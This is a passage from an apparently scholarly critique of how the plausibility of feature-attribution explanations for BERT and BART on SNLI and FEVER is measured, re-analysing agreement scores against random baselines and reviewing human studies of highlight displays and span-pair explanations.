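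Including danglers causes a different problem at the token level. The links cover eight of the two texts' 12 tokens, and the dangler covers the other four. Including the dangler therefore makes every token gold, so any ranking scores 1. Excluding it lowers the score of a token explanation that ranks "catch" and "bus" first, even though those tokens give the best reason.

#### The rules behind the published scores

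Sun and colleagues do not specify most of these choices. They say they calculate AP against the human-annotated token pairs and span pairs, and they list both kinds of pair as part of SpanEx. This suggests, though they do not say so, that they scored token pairs against the low-level links and span pairs against the high-level ones. In that case, they compared the two forms of explanation with different gold annotations. They also do not explain whether a match had to be exact, how they combined the three annotators' annotations or what they did with danglers.

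Sun and colleagues have published their code, including a script for this measure, "agreement_eval.py". The repository's main page lists the script and a separate guide to it but does not describe the matching rules, so anyone trying to reproduce the scores would have to start from the script.

Sun and colleagues' random span pairs scored 33.82 out of 100 for BERT on SNLI, so either they gave credit for partial matches or they drew the random pairs from a short list of likely candidates. With exact matching and pairs drawn from all possible spans, the average score would be close to zero. An SNLI pair with 16 premise tokens and 10 hypothesis tokens has 136 possible spans in the premise and 55 in the hypothesis, which makes 7,480 span pairs. If four of these are gold and a random explanation contains three pairs, as in Sun and colleagues' faithfulness tests, the explanation would include a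 gold pair about once in 600 inputs.

Partial matching would also explain why random token pairs scored only 23.42, since longer spans are more likely to overlap a gold phrase by chance. If the rule allowed partial matches, length alone gave span-pair explanations an advantage over token pairs. Only a comparison with random span pairs of the same length would remove that advantage.

### Labels for single spans

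In *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2022) built a model that labels spans of the hypothesis and derives the overall label from those span labels, instead of explaining a finished prediction.

The model splits the hypothesis into spans at its noun phrases and also combines neighbouring spans. It compares each span with the full premise, hiding the rest of the hypothesis, and classifies whether the span contradicts the premise or adds something new, which makes it neutral. The model labels the whole pair a contradiction if any span is contradictory, neutral if none is contradictory but at least one is neutral, and entailment otherwise.

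In one of the paper's examples, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water. The hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard", and the model labels only that span neutral. A span-pair explanation could not capture this reason because the phrase is a dangler, meaning it has no matching span in the premise. However, the model does not identify which part of the premise a contradictory span conflicts with, so its explanations cannot be scored at the interaction level.

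To test the span labels, Stacey and colleagues used e-SNLI highlights that form a single run of words in the hypothesis. They checked whether each model span containing the whole highlight had the correct label for the pair. If a worker had highlighted "men" and "walking" in the running example, they would have excluded that highlight because the words are not adjacent.

| Training | Accuracy for the whole pair | Accuracy for spans |
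|---|---|---|
| Labels for whole pairs only | 90.33% | 84.75% |
| The same, with longer spans hidden in 10% of examples | 90.33% | 87.91% |
| Labels and e-SNLI highlights | 90.49% | 88.29% |

A standard BERT model labelled 90.77% of the pairs correctly, so the span-based design reduced accuracy very little. Stacey and colleagues hid the longer spans in some training examples because the model otherwise tended to rely on them. This improved the span labels almost as much as training on human highlights did.

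Stacey and colleagues conclude that the model makes sensible decisions about spans, but their test covers only the spans that contain the highlight. The model's score does not drop if it also labels other parts of the hypothesis contradictory or neutral. A model that copied its label for the whole pair onto every span would have a span accuracy of roughly 90%, higher than any in the table, without locating the reason for the label. An IOU F1 score would penalize those extra spans, if the scorer first decided which of the overlapping spans to count as the explanation.

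## Scores on SNLI and FEVER

Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) scored single tokens, token pairs and span pairs in one experiment, which to their knowledge no earlier study had done. The scores first appeared in their preprint, *A Unified Framework for Input Feature Attribution Analysis*, and Sun's thesis reprints them unchanged.

### The experiment

The two models were BERT-base, which has only encoder layers, and BART-base, which has six encoder layers followed by six decoder layers. Both are small, partly because computing Shapley values for larger models would take a great deal of computation. On the full test sets, BERT's F1 scores for predicting labels were 88.43 on SNLI and 89.49 on FEVER, and BART's were 85.40 and 84.88.

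The agreement scores cover only the test inputs that have annotations in SpanEx. Sun and colleagues do not report how often their models labelled these inputs correctly. The annotators explained the correct label, so a model's explanation of a wrong prediction may well differ from theirs. Ray Choudhury and colleagues did not test BART, but they found that the version of BERT used by Sun and colleagues scored above 83% on the FEVER part of SpanEx. Two other versions, which distinguish capital letters, scored 86.2% and 87.2% on the full test set but only 68.9% and 46.8% on the SpanEx part.

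Two datasets, two models and three attribution techniques give 12 settings. Each setting has three token-level scores, one for each form of explanation, but only two interaction-level scores, because single-token explanations contain no pairs.

#### Equal token budgets

Sun and colleagues give every form of explanation the same budget of distinct tokens, set by the top span pairs.

The budget equalizes the number of tokens but not the number of pairs. In the running example, the top span pair is "Two women" with "Two men", which contains four tokens, so the token explanation uses its top four tokens. The token-pair explanation uses two pairs if its top pairs are "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking", and more if its top pairs repeat a word.

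The paper gives no cut-off for the agreement scores, so the budget may have covered most of the text, as the high random scores suggest. The Louvain algorithm puts every token in a community, so a full list of span pairs leaves out only tokens whose community has no words from the other text.

#### Random baselines

Each form has its own baseline of random tokens, token pairs or span pairs. The number of random pieces matches the average number of span pairs that the methods produced per input. The paper does not state this number, but it can be estimated from the complexity scores, which measure how evenly an explanation spreads its attribution scores and have a maximum of ln k for k pieces. For BERT, the average maximum is 2.62 on SNLI and 3.18 on FEVER, which corresponds to roughly 14 and 24 span pairs per input.

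Many SNLI hypotheses have fewer than 14 tokens. If each community produced only one span pair, as the paper describes, an input could not have more span pairs than hypothesis tokens. The researchers therefore probably combined all the spans within a community, as Ray Choudhury and colleagues did.

### The published scores

The next two tables show the mean average precision on a scale of 0 to 100. In the column for Integrated Gradients, the scores for token pairs and span pairs come from layer-wise attention attribution.

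**Interaction-level agreement**

| Dataset, model | Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Span pairs | 30.18 | 57.40 | 39.40 | 33.82 |
| SNLI, BERT | Token pairs | 29.02 | 37.02 | 35.06 | 23.42 |
| SNLI, BART | Span pairs | 37.36 | 47.33 | 34.18 | 28.25 |
| SNLI, BART | Token pairs | 32.36 | 35.17 | 33.06 | 13.80 |
| FEVER, BERT | Span pairs | 19.92 | 28.12 | 27.45 | 19.33 |
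| FEVER, BERT | Token pairs | 3.96 | 10.27 | 21.30 | 10.23 |
| FEVER, BART | Span pairs | 22.86 | 20.66 | 18.72 | 16.76 |
| FEVER, BART | Token pairs | 4.71 | 2.64 | 10.54 | 8.64 |

**Token-level agreement**

| Dataset, model | Explanation | Shapley | Attention | Integrated Gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Span pairs | 75.63 | 78.26 | 76.52 | 76.96 |
| SNLI, BERT | Token pairs | 74.89 | 79.60 | 73.19 | 74.96 |
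| SNLI, BERT | Single tokens | 75.54 | 77.62 | 70.74 | 76.33 |
| SNLI, BART | Span pairs | 80.16 | 76.28 | 82.76 | 70.04 |
| SNLI, BART | Token pairs | 84.90 | 75.92 | 86.06 | 75.32 |
| SNLI, BART | Single tokens | 65.74 | 73.71 | 70.44 | 73.34 |
| FEVER, BERT | Span pairs | 66.95 | 68.71 | 72.24 | 67.50 |
| FEVER, BERT | Token pairs | 66.90 | 67.29 | 70.50 | 65.86 |
| FEVER, BERT | Single tokens | 58.07 | 56.88 | 61.07 | 63.10 |
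| FEVER, BART | Span pairs | 68.77 | 65.33 | 70.22 | 69.51 |
| FEVER, BART | Token pairs | 67.01 | 63.40 | 70.98 | 68.11 |
| FEVER, BART | Single tokens | 59.43 | 52.15 | 57.56 | 60.93 |

At the interaction level, span pairs score higher than token pairs in all 12 comparisons, by 1.1 to 20.4 points. At the token level, span pairs have the highest score in eight settings and token pairs in four. Single tokens come last in 11 of the 12. They beat their random baseline only twice, both times with attention on SNLI, by 1.3 points for BERT and 0.4 for BART.

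The attribution technique can matter more than the form of explanation. For BERT on SNLI, span pairs score 27 points higher with attention than with Shapley values, which is more than any difference between span pairs and token pairs. But no technique is best in every case. Sun and colleagues write that both kinds of pair perform worst at the interaction level when they come from Shapley values, but this is true in five of the eight cases. For BART on FEVER, Shapley values give the best span pairs, and attention gives the worst token pairs.

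### Scores relative to chance

Sun and colleagues compare some of their results with the random baselines but do not report the differences. Subtracting each baseline from the matching score changes several conclusions.

For BERT's span pairs with attention on SNLI, the token-level score is 1.3 points above chance, while the interaction-level score is 23.6 points above it. The interaction-level score is therefore more informative, even though it is lower.

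The other results follow the same pattern. At the interaction level, 20 of the 24 scores are above chance, though one by only 0.04 points, compared with only 17 of the 36 at the token level. The largest token-level margins are for BART on SNLI, where span pairs from layer-wise attention attribution score 12.7 points above chance and token pairs 10.7.

#### Span pairs against token pairs

The next table shows how far each interaction-level score is above or below the random baseline for the same form of explanation.

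| Dataset, model | Technique | Span pairs | Token pairs | Further above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, BERT | Shapley | −3.6 | +5.6 | Token pairs |
| SNLI, BERT | Attention | +23.6 | +13.6 | Span pairs |
| SNLI, BERT | Integrated Gradients | +5.6 | +11.6 | Token pairs |
| SNLI, BART | Shapley | +9.1 | +18.6 | Token pairs |
| SNLI, BART | Attention | +19.1 | +21.4 | Token pairs |
| SNLI, BART | Integrated Gradients | +5.9 | +19.3 | Token pairs |
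| FEVER, BERT | Shapley | +0.6 | −6.3 | Span pairs |
| FEVER, BERT | Attention | +8.8 | 0.0 | Span pairs |
| FEVER, BERT | Integrated Gradients | +8.1 | +11.1 | Token pairs |
| FEVER, BART | Shapley | +6.1 | −3.9 | Span pairs |
| FEVER, BART | Attention | +3.9 | −6.0 | Span pairs |
| FEVER, BART | Integrated Gradients | +2.0 | +1.9 | Span pairs |

Span pairs lead in all 12 comparisons, but when scores are compared by how far they are above chance, span and token pairs lead in six each. Token pairs are further above chance in five of the six SNLI comparisons, and span pairs in five of the six FEVER comparisons, although one of those leads is only 0.06 points before rounding.

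The number of wins for each measure depends slightly on how the scores are corrected for chance. Dividing each margin over chance by the largest possible margin, as in the formula for corrected scores, gives span pairs a seventh win, for BART with attention on SNLI. In that comparison, span pairs achieve 27% of the possible improvement over chance and token pairs achieve 25%. The winners of the other 11 comparisons stay the same.

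#### How reliable the baselines are

The random scores differ between BERT and BART although the human annotations are the same. On SNLI, random token pairs score 23.42 for BERT and 13.80 for BART, and random span pairs score 33.82 and 28.25. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, since Atanasova and colleagues' random baseline hardly changed when they repeated it. The two models split words into tokens differently, and the number of random pieces depends on how many span pairs each model's explanations contain. Either could affect the baseline, but the paper does not discuss the difference.

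If BERT's SNLI baselines were also used for BART, span pairs would score further above chance than token pairs with attention (13.5 points compared with 11.8). Token pairs would still score further above chance with Shapley values and layer-wise attention attribution, so their advantage on SNLI is fairly stable for those two techniques but not for attention.

Two details of the procedure may also favour token pairs. The first is the length of the random lists. According to the paper, the random token-pair list has as many pairs as the average span-pair list, about 14 for BERT on SNLI, but the real token-pair list must cover as many tokens as the span pairs do. Covering a 16-token premise takes at least 16 pairs, and usually many more because pairs repeat words. A shorter random list has fewer chances to include a gold pair, so the baseline for token pairs may be too low.

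The baseline for span pairs may be too high. The paper does not give the lengths of the random spans, but if every possible span were equally likely, they would average six tokens in a 16-token premise and four in a 10-token hypothesis. Many extracted spans are probably shorter than this. Ray Choudhury and colleagues avoided the problem in their own tests of the human annotations by giving random spans the same length distribution as the annotated ones.

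The tie at six each shows that the raw 12-to-0 result is too weak to establish that span pairs are better, but it is not firm evidence that the two forms are equally good.

### Whether pairing is hard

Sun and colleagues conclude from the gap between the two levels that pairing is hard. On SNLI, the gap is 20.9 points for BERT's span pairs with attention, but 43.1 points, more than twice as large, for random span pairs.

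The margins over chance are better evidence that pairing is difficult. Even the best result achieves only 36% of the possible improvement over chance. Of the 12 span-pair scores, only the two for attention on SNLI are more than 10 points above chance, and one is below chance.

A perfect score is also unrealistic, because people do not agree perfectly about pairs. When one SpanEx annotator marked a high-level SNLI pair, another had a 56% chance of marking exactly the same one. Scoring each annotator's links against the others' with the same script would show how well a person does on this measure. Sun and colleagues do not report such a score, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 57.40 and 100 is due to the method.

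### Coherence or length

Sun and colleagues attribute the higher agreement of span pairs to their semantic coherence, meaning that a phrase makes more sense than an isolated word. They conclude that span pairs are more plausible to people. *Graph-Guided Textual Explanation Generation Framework* (2024), which the same three researchers wrote with others, repeats this conclusion and cites the experiment as support.

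The random baselines are a problem for this account. A random span can begin or end anywhere, so it has no particular coherence. Yet random span pairs beat random token pairs by 8.1 to 14.5 points in all four combinations of dataset and model. Something other than coherence must produce that advantage, and length is the most obvious candidate.

The running example shows how longer spans could make a match more likely. Suppose the gold pair is "Two women" with "Two men", and a predicted pair counts as a match if it shares a token with the gold pair in both texts. A random token pair has a one-in-four chance of matching. A random pair of two-token spans has a four-in-nine chance, because two of the three possible spans in each sentence overlap the gold phrase.

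The baselines for token pairs are further evidence that Sun and colleagues gave credit for partial matches. An SNLI input with 16 premise tokens and 10 hypothesis tokens has 160 possible token pairs. If four were gold and only exact matches counted, a random ranking would score about 5, far below the reported 13.80 and 23.42. If every token pair inside a linked pair of phrases counted as gold, a random ranking would score much closer to these figures (21 with 30 gold pairs, for example).

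If the researchers used different gold links for the two forms, that could also contribute to the difference.

Coherence could still explain part of the advantage that span pairs keep over token pairs after the correction for chance. On SNLI, span pairs keep an advantage only for BERT with attention, where they lead token pairs by 20.4 points and random span pairs lead random token pairs by 10.4. On FEVER, span pairs keep an advantage in five comparisons, but token pairs score below chance in three of these, so the advantage may come as much from the weakness of token pairs as from the quality of spans.

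Grouping could also improve the ranking without making it more coherent. A span pair's score combines many token-pair scores, so errors in individual scores may partly cancel out. For BART with attention on FEVER, token pairs score 2.64, while span pairs built from the same attention weights score 20.66. More than eight points of this difference also appear between the random baselines, and the cancelling of errors could explain some of the rest.

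A better test of coherence would compare random pairs of complete grammatical phrases with random pairs of arbitrary spans of the same lengths, so that neither length nor the model could cause a difference between them. The experiment includes neither this comparison nor a direct measure of whether the extracted spans form sensible phrases.

### Why FEVER scores are lower

Interaction-level scores are much lower on FEVER, where the best is 28.12, than on SNLI, where the best is 57.40. This is partly because FEVER inputs are longer and contain more possible pairs, which lowers the chance level. But the methods also improve on chance by less on FEVER. The table shows the average margin over chance across both models and all three techniques.

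| Explanation | SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| Span pairs | +9.9 | +4.9 |
| Token pairs | +15.0 | −0.5 |

Token-pair explanations score no better than chance on FEVER on average, although layer-wise attention attribution beats chance for both models. One reason may be that most of the low-level gold links join repeated words. A method that focuses on the words that differ between the claim and the evidence would rank these links near the bottom and could easily score below chance.

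SpanEx also has complications on FEVER that do not arise on SNLI. The evidence begins with the title of its Wikipedia page, and annotators had to link a phrase in the claim to every matching phrase in both the title and the text. In one example from the guidelines, they had to link "Sabbir Khan" in the claim to the same name in the title and to "he" in the evidence sentence. An explanation that links the two names but misses the pronoun would lose points, even if the pronoun did not affect the model's decision.

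Some high-level spans are also longer on FEVER. Antonym spans average 6.5 tokens, compared with 4.4 on SNLI, although the more common synonym spans are slightly shorter. Ray Choudhury and colleagues suspect that FEVER's high-level spans contain many unnecessary words and suggest shortening them. Under a measure based on overlap, an explanation with only the essential words could fail to match.

Neutral inputs make up 40% of the FEVER part and 33% of the SNLI part. The reason for a neutral label is often a dangler that no pair can represent.

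### Which tokens counted as gold

The low token-level scores may result from how the researchers chose the gold tokens, rather than from people and models relying on different words.

#### FEVER

On FEVER, the gold tokens come from SpanEx's token pairs. Most of those pairs link repeated words, so many gold tokens are words that appear in both texts.

Suppose the claim is "Tim Roth is an American actor" and the evidence is "Tim Roth is an English actor". An annotator would link "American" with "English", and the automatic links would add "Tim", "Roth" and "actor". The gold annotation then contains eight of the 12 tokens, although only "American" and "English" determine the label.

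An explanation could rank those two words at the top and still score below chance. If it ranked "is" and "an" from both texts next and the repeated content words last, its AP would be 0.67, compared with an expected AP of 0.73 for a random ranking.

All six single-token scores on FEVER are 1.5 to 8.8 points below chance. The example does not prove that the gold tokens caused this, and the methods may have ranked the words badly. But these scores cannot distinguish a bad explanation from a good one that omits repeated words.

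#### SNLI

The source of the gold tokens for SNLI is unclear. The paper's appendix lists e-SNLI highlights as the gold annotation for single tokens, but in its description of the measure, they come from the linked pairs. The random scores fit only the linked pairs, because the e-SNLI highlights are too sparse to produce those scores.

The links probably come from more than one annotator. Ray Choudhury and colleagues' counts and average span lengths imply that one annotator's high-level links cover at most about 14 tokens of a typical 27-token SNLI input, while the random scores imply 19 or 20. Merging several annotators' links could easily produce the higher number.

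This choice puts single tokens at a disadvantage because a token explanation ranks the words that mattered most, while the links include every phrase with a counterpart in the other text. Atanasova and colleagues found that gradient explanations of BERT scored twice as high as random ones when compared with e-SNLI highlights. Reporting scores against both gold annotations would have shown how much of the poor result for single tokens depends on the choice of annotation.

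### Missing measures of uncertainty

Sun and colleagues report one score for each method, without significance tests, confidence intervals or results from retrained models. The number of inputs is large enough to keep sampling error small. AP lies between 0 and 1, so the standard error of an average cannot exceed 0.8 points for the 3,865 SNLI inputs or 0.9 points for the FEVER inputs. The 20.4-point lead of span pairs for BERT with attention on SNLI is therefore too large to be explained by which inputs were sampled.

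Differences of about one point are much less certain. On SNLI, for example, span pairs beat token pairs by 1.2 points for BERT with Shapley values and by 1.1 points for BART with layer-wise attention attribution. On FEVER, span pairs for BERT with Shapley values lead token pairs by 0.05 points at the token level, which is effectively a tie. Single tokens beat chance in two cases, but those margins are also too small to be conclusive.

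Scores can also change when researchers retrain the same model, and a larger sample would not measure that variation. Atanasova and colleagues trained five versions of each model. In one of their faithfulness tests on e-SNLI, LIME's score had a standard deviation of 10.8 points across versions of a Transformer model. Agreement scores may vary less, but a similar spread would be larger than most of the margins over chance in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

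The 12 comparisons between span pairs and token pairs are not independent either. They involve only four trained models and two sets of annotations, and each span-pair explanation is derived from the same token-pair scores as the token-pair explanation it is compared with. If the comparisons were 12 separate coin tosses, the chance of a given method winning all of them would be one in 4,096, but a flaw in the matching rule or the gold links could bias all 12 in the same direction.

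## Whether agreement shows that people find an explanation plausible

Agreement can be evidence of plausibility because annotators marked the words that justify a label, and an explanation containing the same words gives the same justification. Readers think much as annotators do, so they should find it convincing. This argument holds only if the model predicted the label that the annotators justified and their marks cover the reasons that readers would accept. It also assumes that readers understand a display of highlights or links as its designers intended.

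In discussing the limits of their experiment, Sun and colleagues write that agreement captures alignment with human reasoning, "ensuring explanations are plausible", and that human evaluation is therefore not necessarily required at this stage. They add that such evaluation is slow and costly, and that people's judgements vary. Elsewhere they say only that agreement can indicate plausibility, and they recommend checking, possibly with human studies, whether their measures match how useful explanations are in practice.

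Variation in human judgements is a weak reason to prefer agreement scores, because the gold annotations are also human judgements and vary a great deal between annotators.

Sun's thesis treats agreement only as a proxy for plausibility and lists human ratings of explanations as a separate method. It also distinguishes plausibility from utility, which is how much an explanation helps someone achieve a goal, such as deciding when to rely on a model. Agreement can be a useful proxy without guaranteeing plausibility, but only if it tracks what people say when researchers ask them whether an explanation is plausible.

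The stronger claim, that agreement ensures plausibility, is hard to reconcile with the published scores. For BERT on SNLI, random span pairs had nearly the same token-level agreement as the best extracted pairs. If the claim were true, readers should find the random pairs almost as convincing as the best extracted ones. It is more reasonable to claim that only the margin over chance matters, or only interaction-level agreement, where the gap between random and extracted pairs is much wider. Either claim would still need evidence from readers.

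Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that tests of faithfulness have a similar problem, with overlooked logical errors that make comparisons unfair. They advise researchers to reduce these errors before trying to improve their scores. The same advice makes sense for agreement, since a model can raise its agreement score by learning which words annotators tend to mark.

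### When the model predicts another label

The annotators of e-SNLI and SpanEx justified the correct label. Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, point out that e-SNLI highlights are therefore not explanations of a classifier's predictions. This matters little when the classifier is right, because readers can judge the words as reasons for the same label. When the classifier is wrong, an explanation can match the annotation but make no sense as a reason for the predicted label.

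Suppose a model labels the pair "Two women are running" and "Two men are walking" as neutral, and its explanation links "women" with "men" and "running" with "walking". An annotator would choose the same links, so the agreement is perfect. But these links support the label "contradiction", and a reader who sees them next to the label "neutral" will probably be puzzled.

A wrong prediction can also come with an explanation that looks sensible. If the hypothesis is "Two women are running to catch a bus" and the model predicts entailment, it might link "Two women" and "are running" with the same phrases in the premise. These links have perfect interaction-level agreement if danglers do not count. An e-SNLI worker would highlight words about the bus, so an explanation containing only these links would score zero against the highlights. Readers may accept both the label and the explanation if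 they overlook the bus, but will reject both if they notice it.

Such cases are common enough to affect an average agreement score. The SNLI F1 scores of Sun and colleagues' two models suggest that the models misclassify roughly one in eight annotated inputs, if those inputs are about as hard as the rest of the test set. Separate agreement scores for correct and incorrect predictions would show how much the errors matter.

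### Other good reasons

A low agreement score is weak evidence that an explanation is implausible, since the annotator may have marked a different but equally valid reason. Comparing each explanation with the most similar annotation, as Glockner and colleagues did for FEVER evidence, would reduce this problem but not remove it, because a few annotators may miss some valid reasons.

A difference in average agreement between two methods can also reflect the annotators' habits. Suppose both methods give a valid reason for every contradiction, but one tends to pick nouns and the other verbs. If annotators usually mark nouns, the first method will score higher even if readers find both equally convincing.

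An annotation can also contain less than readers want, so an explanation can match an e-SNLI worker's single reason exactly and still omit something important. In *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025) analysed which qualities of written answers to mathematical and logical questions predicted people's preferences. Correctness, completeness and plausibility, which they define as sounding right whether or not it is true, were among the best predictors. This is some evidence that readers care about completeness, and a reason to doubt that matching one annotator's choice is enough, although readers may expect different things from a few highlighted words than from a written answer.

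### How readers interpret highlights

Token explanations usually show words in shades of one colour, with darker shades for higher attribution scores. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand these displays correctly. Participants saw 150 coloured sentences, one at a time, and rated from 1 to 7 how important a given word was to the model.

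| Model's supposed task | Language | Participants | Ratings | Source of the colours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | English | 50 | 7,500 | Random |
| Fact-checking | German | 25 | 3,750 | Random |
| Judging the sentiment of reviews | English | 60 | 9,000 | Integrated Gradients |

The random colours let the researchers separate the effect of a word's colour from the effects of the word itself. In the third study, each participant saw a third of the sentences in the ordinary colour display and the rest in two alternative displays.

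Colour had by far the strongest effect in the first study, so people largely followed the display. But word length also affected their ratings in all three studies. In the first, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suggest that the ratings rose at first because longer words have a larger coloured area. Bar charts, an alternative display, removed the effect of length.

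In the running example, readers might therefore consider "walking" more important than "men" even if both had the same colour. An agreement score would not reflect this, because it depends only on which words the explanation contains and how it ranks them.

Readers' own opinions also affected their ratings. In the first study, participants rated strongly positive or negative words higher than the words' colour alone would explain. One participant gave a red full stop a 3 because they could not see why it would be important. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly rated how important the words seemed to them, because that was easier than judging how important the words were to the model.

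This habit gives the argument from agreement some support. If readers judge highlights by their own understanding of the text, they should be more comfortable with highlights that match what most people would mark. The study did not test this directly, because participants judged how important a word was to the model, not whether the explanation was convincing.

Readers may also misunderstand what the highlights are for. According to Schuff and colleagues, Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish highlights that summarise everything needed for the decision from highlights that point to some of the evidence that influenced it. If only "women" and "men" are coloured, a reader who expects a full summary may conclude that the model ignored the verbs, while a reader who expects only some of the evidence would have no reason to think so.

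#### The effect of neighbouring words

A word's neighbours can also change how important it seems. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate the importance of words in 150 Wikipedia sentences that a fact-checking model had supposedly coloured. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from Shapley values for the other 36.

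In the experiment with random colours, a word's importance rating moved towards the colour of the word on its left if the two formed a phrase. In "New York", a dark "New" could make a paler "York" seem more important. Neighbours outside the phrase had the opposite effect, so a dark one made the word seem less important. In the experiment with Shapley values, the phrase effect came from the word on the right, and its direction depended on how dark the rated word was.

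Jacovi and colleagues question whether researchers should keep displaying importance word by word. Their result supports trying displays that mark whole phrases, because people evidently do not read the words in a phrase independently. But no participant saw such a display, so the result does not establish that phrases work better. Neither study tested links between two texts, which a reader needs in order to understand a token-pair or span-pair explanation.

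### Guessing the label from selected words

Treviso and Martins treat an explanation as a message. An explainer selects words from the input, and a reader tries to guess the classifier's prediction from those words. For SNLI, the reader sees the whole hypothesis but only the selected words of the premise, in shuffled order. They gave 200 pairs to two people and trained a simple model to do the same task.

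The table shows the results for the four explainers that used the same classifier. "Erasure" repeatedly selects the word with the most attention, removes it and runs the classifier again. The jointly trained explainer learned to choose words that would help the machine reader.

| Explainer | Premise words shown | People matched the classifier | People matched the correct label | Machine reader matched the classifier |
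|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 4 | 72.50% | 83.50% | 73.50% |
| Gradient × input | 4 | 65.75% | 76.75% | 72.50% |
| Attention | 4 | 72.00% | 82.75% | 76.50% |
| Jointly trained | 2.8 on average | 58.00% | 70.00% | 93.50% |

With every explainer, people's answers matched the correct label more often than they matched the classifier's prediction, by about 11 or 12 percentage points. People apparently used the words to work out the answer themselves, so they often gave the correct label when the classifier was wrong. This fits Schuff and colleagues' finding that people rely on their own view of the text when interpreting a model's explanation.

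The study does not show how much the selected words helped, because it did not test people with only the hypothesis. A machine reader given only the hypothesis already matched the classifier about 74% of the time.

#### Human highlights as explanations

Treviso and Martins also showed people the premise words that e-SNLI workers had highlighted. These explanations have perfect agreement because they are the gold annotation. The readers recovered the correct label 83.25% of the time from an average of 2.8 words.

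This figure is not comparable with those in the table. The workers could not highlight premise words in neutral pairs, so the researchers removed those pairs. That left only two labels, entailment and contradiction, which made the correct one easier to guess.

Even so, the readers failed to recover the label in about one case in six. The shuffled word order probably caused some of these failures, and people do not always agree on SNLI labels even when they see both sentences in full. The result still illustrates that words which seemed sufficient to an annotator, who knew the label and had read the whole premise, may not be enough for someone else. It is only indirect evidence about plausibility, because a reader could guess the label correctly and still think the selected words were a poor reason for it.

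### Ratings of explanations based on span pairs

Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, asked people to rank explanations that a language model wrote using pairs of text spans. Their system, CLUE, explains why a fact-checking model is uncertain about a claim given two pieces of evidence. It extracts span pairs from attention weights with the Louvain algorithm, and another language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE then puts the top three pairs in a prompt, and the fact-checking model writes the explanation.

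A second version of CLUE uses the same prompt but also steers the model's attention towards the extracted spans while it writes. The researchers compared both versions with a baseline in which the model had to find the relevant spans itself.

Twelve people each ranked the three explanations for ten of the 40 claims on five criteria, which gave 120 rankings per criterion. The claims came from HealthVer, a dataset of health claims, and DRUID, a dataset of claims from real fact-checks. The table shows the average rank, where 1 is best.

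| Criterion | Baseline | CLUE | CLUE with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 2.025 | 1.892 | 1.867 |
| Coverage of important points | 1.967 | 1.775 | 1.758 |
| Lack of redundancy | 2.050 | 1.908 | 1.833 |
| Consistency with the input | 1.875 | 1.783 | 1.817 |
| Overall quality | 1.967 | 1.908 | 1.925 |

The version with steering followed the extracted spans more closely. On HealthVer, for example, its explanations mentioned 44% of the supplied span pairs, compared with 33% without steering. The researchers see a mild trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility, because steering improved their faithfulness score but slightly lowered the ranking for overall quality. In the published ranks, people rated the version with steering as more helpful, although Sun's thesis states the opposite.

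The differences are too small to establish a trade-off in either direction. Across all 120 rankings, the gap is two rank places in total for overall quality and three for helpfulness. The averages also combine opposite results, because steering ranked better on all five criteria for DRUID and worse on all five for HealthVer. Participants barely agreed with each other about overall quality. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was between 0.002 and 0.158 in the four groups of claims.

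The preference for CLUE over the baseline is also less clear than it first appears, because two of the three explanations people ranked came from CLUE. Random rankings would put one of those two first about 67% of the time. Sun, Warren and colleagues report that people ranked a CLUE explanation first 67% to 78% of the time, depending on the criterion and dataset. Across both datasets, the figure was 73% for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality.

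The study is at most indirect evidence about agreement scores, because the participants judged written explanations of uncertainty, not highlighted spans, and the researchers did not compare the spans with human annotations. The researchers suspect that incomplete phrases among the extracted spans made some explanations less natural. If so, readers might be even less satisfied with the spans before a language model turns them into sentences.

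Readers may also check the evidence themselves. Sun's thesis summarises another fact-checking study, by Warren and colleagues, in which participants saw a claim and a model's verdict and could open two evidence passages. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the model's uncertainty. Of all participants, 64% opened both passages for every claim, and only three people never opened any. A reader who has checked the evidence can notice that an otherwise convincing explanation leaves out something relevant.

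None of these studies had people rate both token and span explanations of the same SNLI or FEVER pairs. That comparison is needed to test whether span explanations' higher agreement with human rationales makes them more plausible. Raters would have to see the model's predicted label, and some of the explanations should be random spans of the same length, so that researchers could check whether ratings rise with agreement or only with the amount of text.

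### A second model in place of readers

Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a person or another model predict the output of the model being explained. Sun and colleagues measured it with a second model to approximate how useful an explanation is to people. They cite a 2022 study by Pruthi and colleagues as evidence that automated simulatability correlates with human evaluations.

For each explanation method, the researchers trained a new model to reproduce the predictions of BERT or BART. The new model had the same architecture as the original and received each input with its explanation in both training and testing. They then compared its F1 score with that of a model trained without explanations. Each span-pair explanation consisted of only the top pair, and the other explanations contained the same number of tokens as that pair.

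The researchers added the explanation to the input in two ways. In one, they put markers and a rank around the relevant words in the text. In the other, they repeated the words at the end of the input. The table shows how often span pairs gave the highest F1 score, out of six combinations of dataset and attribution technique.

| Model | Words marked in the text | Words repeated at the end |
|---|---|---|
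| BERT | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| BART | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

According to the paper's text, span pairs were best in 9 of the 12 cases with markers, but the scores in its tables show 10. With repeated words, they were best in 8. For BERT, the preferred form of explanation therefore depends heavily on a formatting choice unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

The average gains are more stable. Across all 12 cases, span pairs raised the F1 score by 4.8 points with markers and 4.2 with repeated words. Single tokens raised it by 3.1 and 2.9 points, and token pairs by 3.0 and 2.2. This is reasonable evidence that span pairs help a second model most on average. But the tables contain no results for random explanations, so they do not show how much of the gain depends on choosing the right words.

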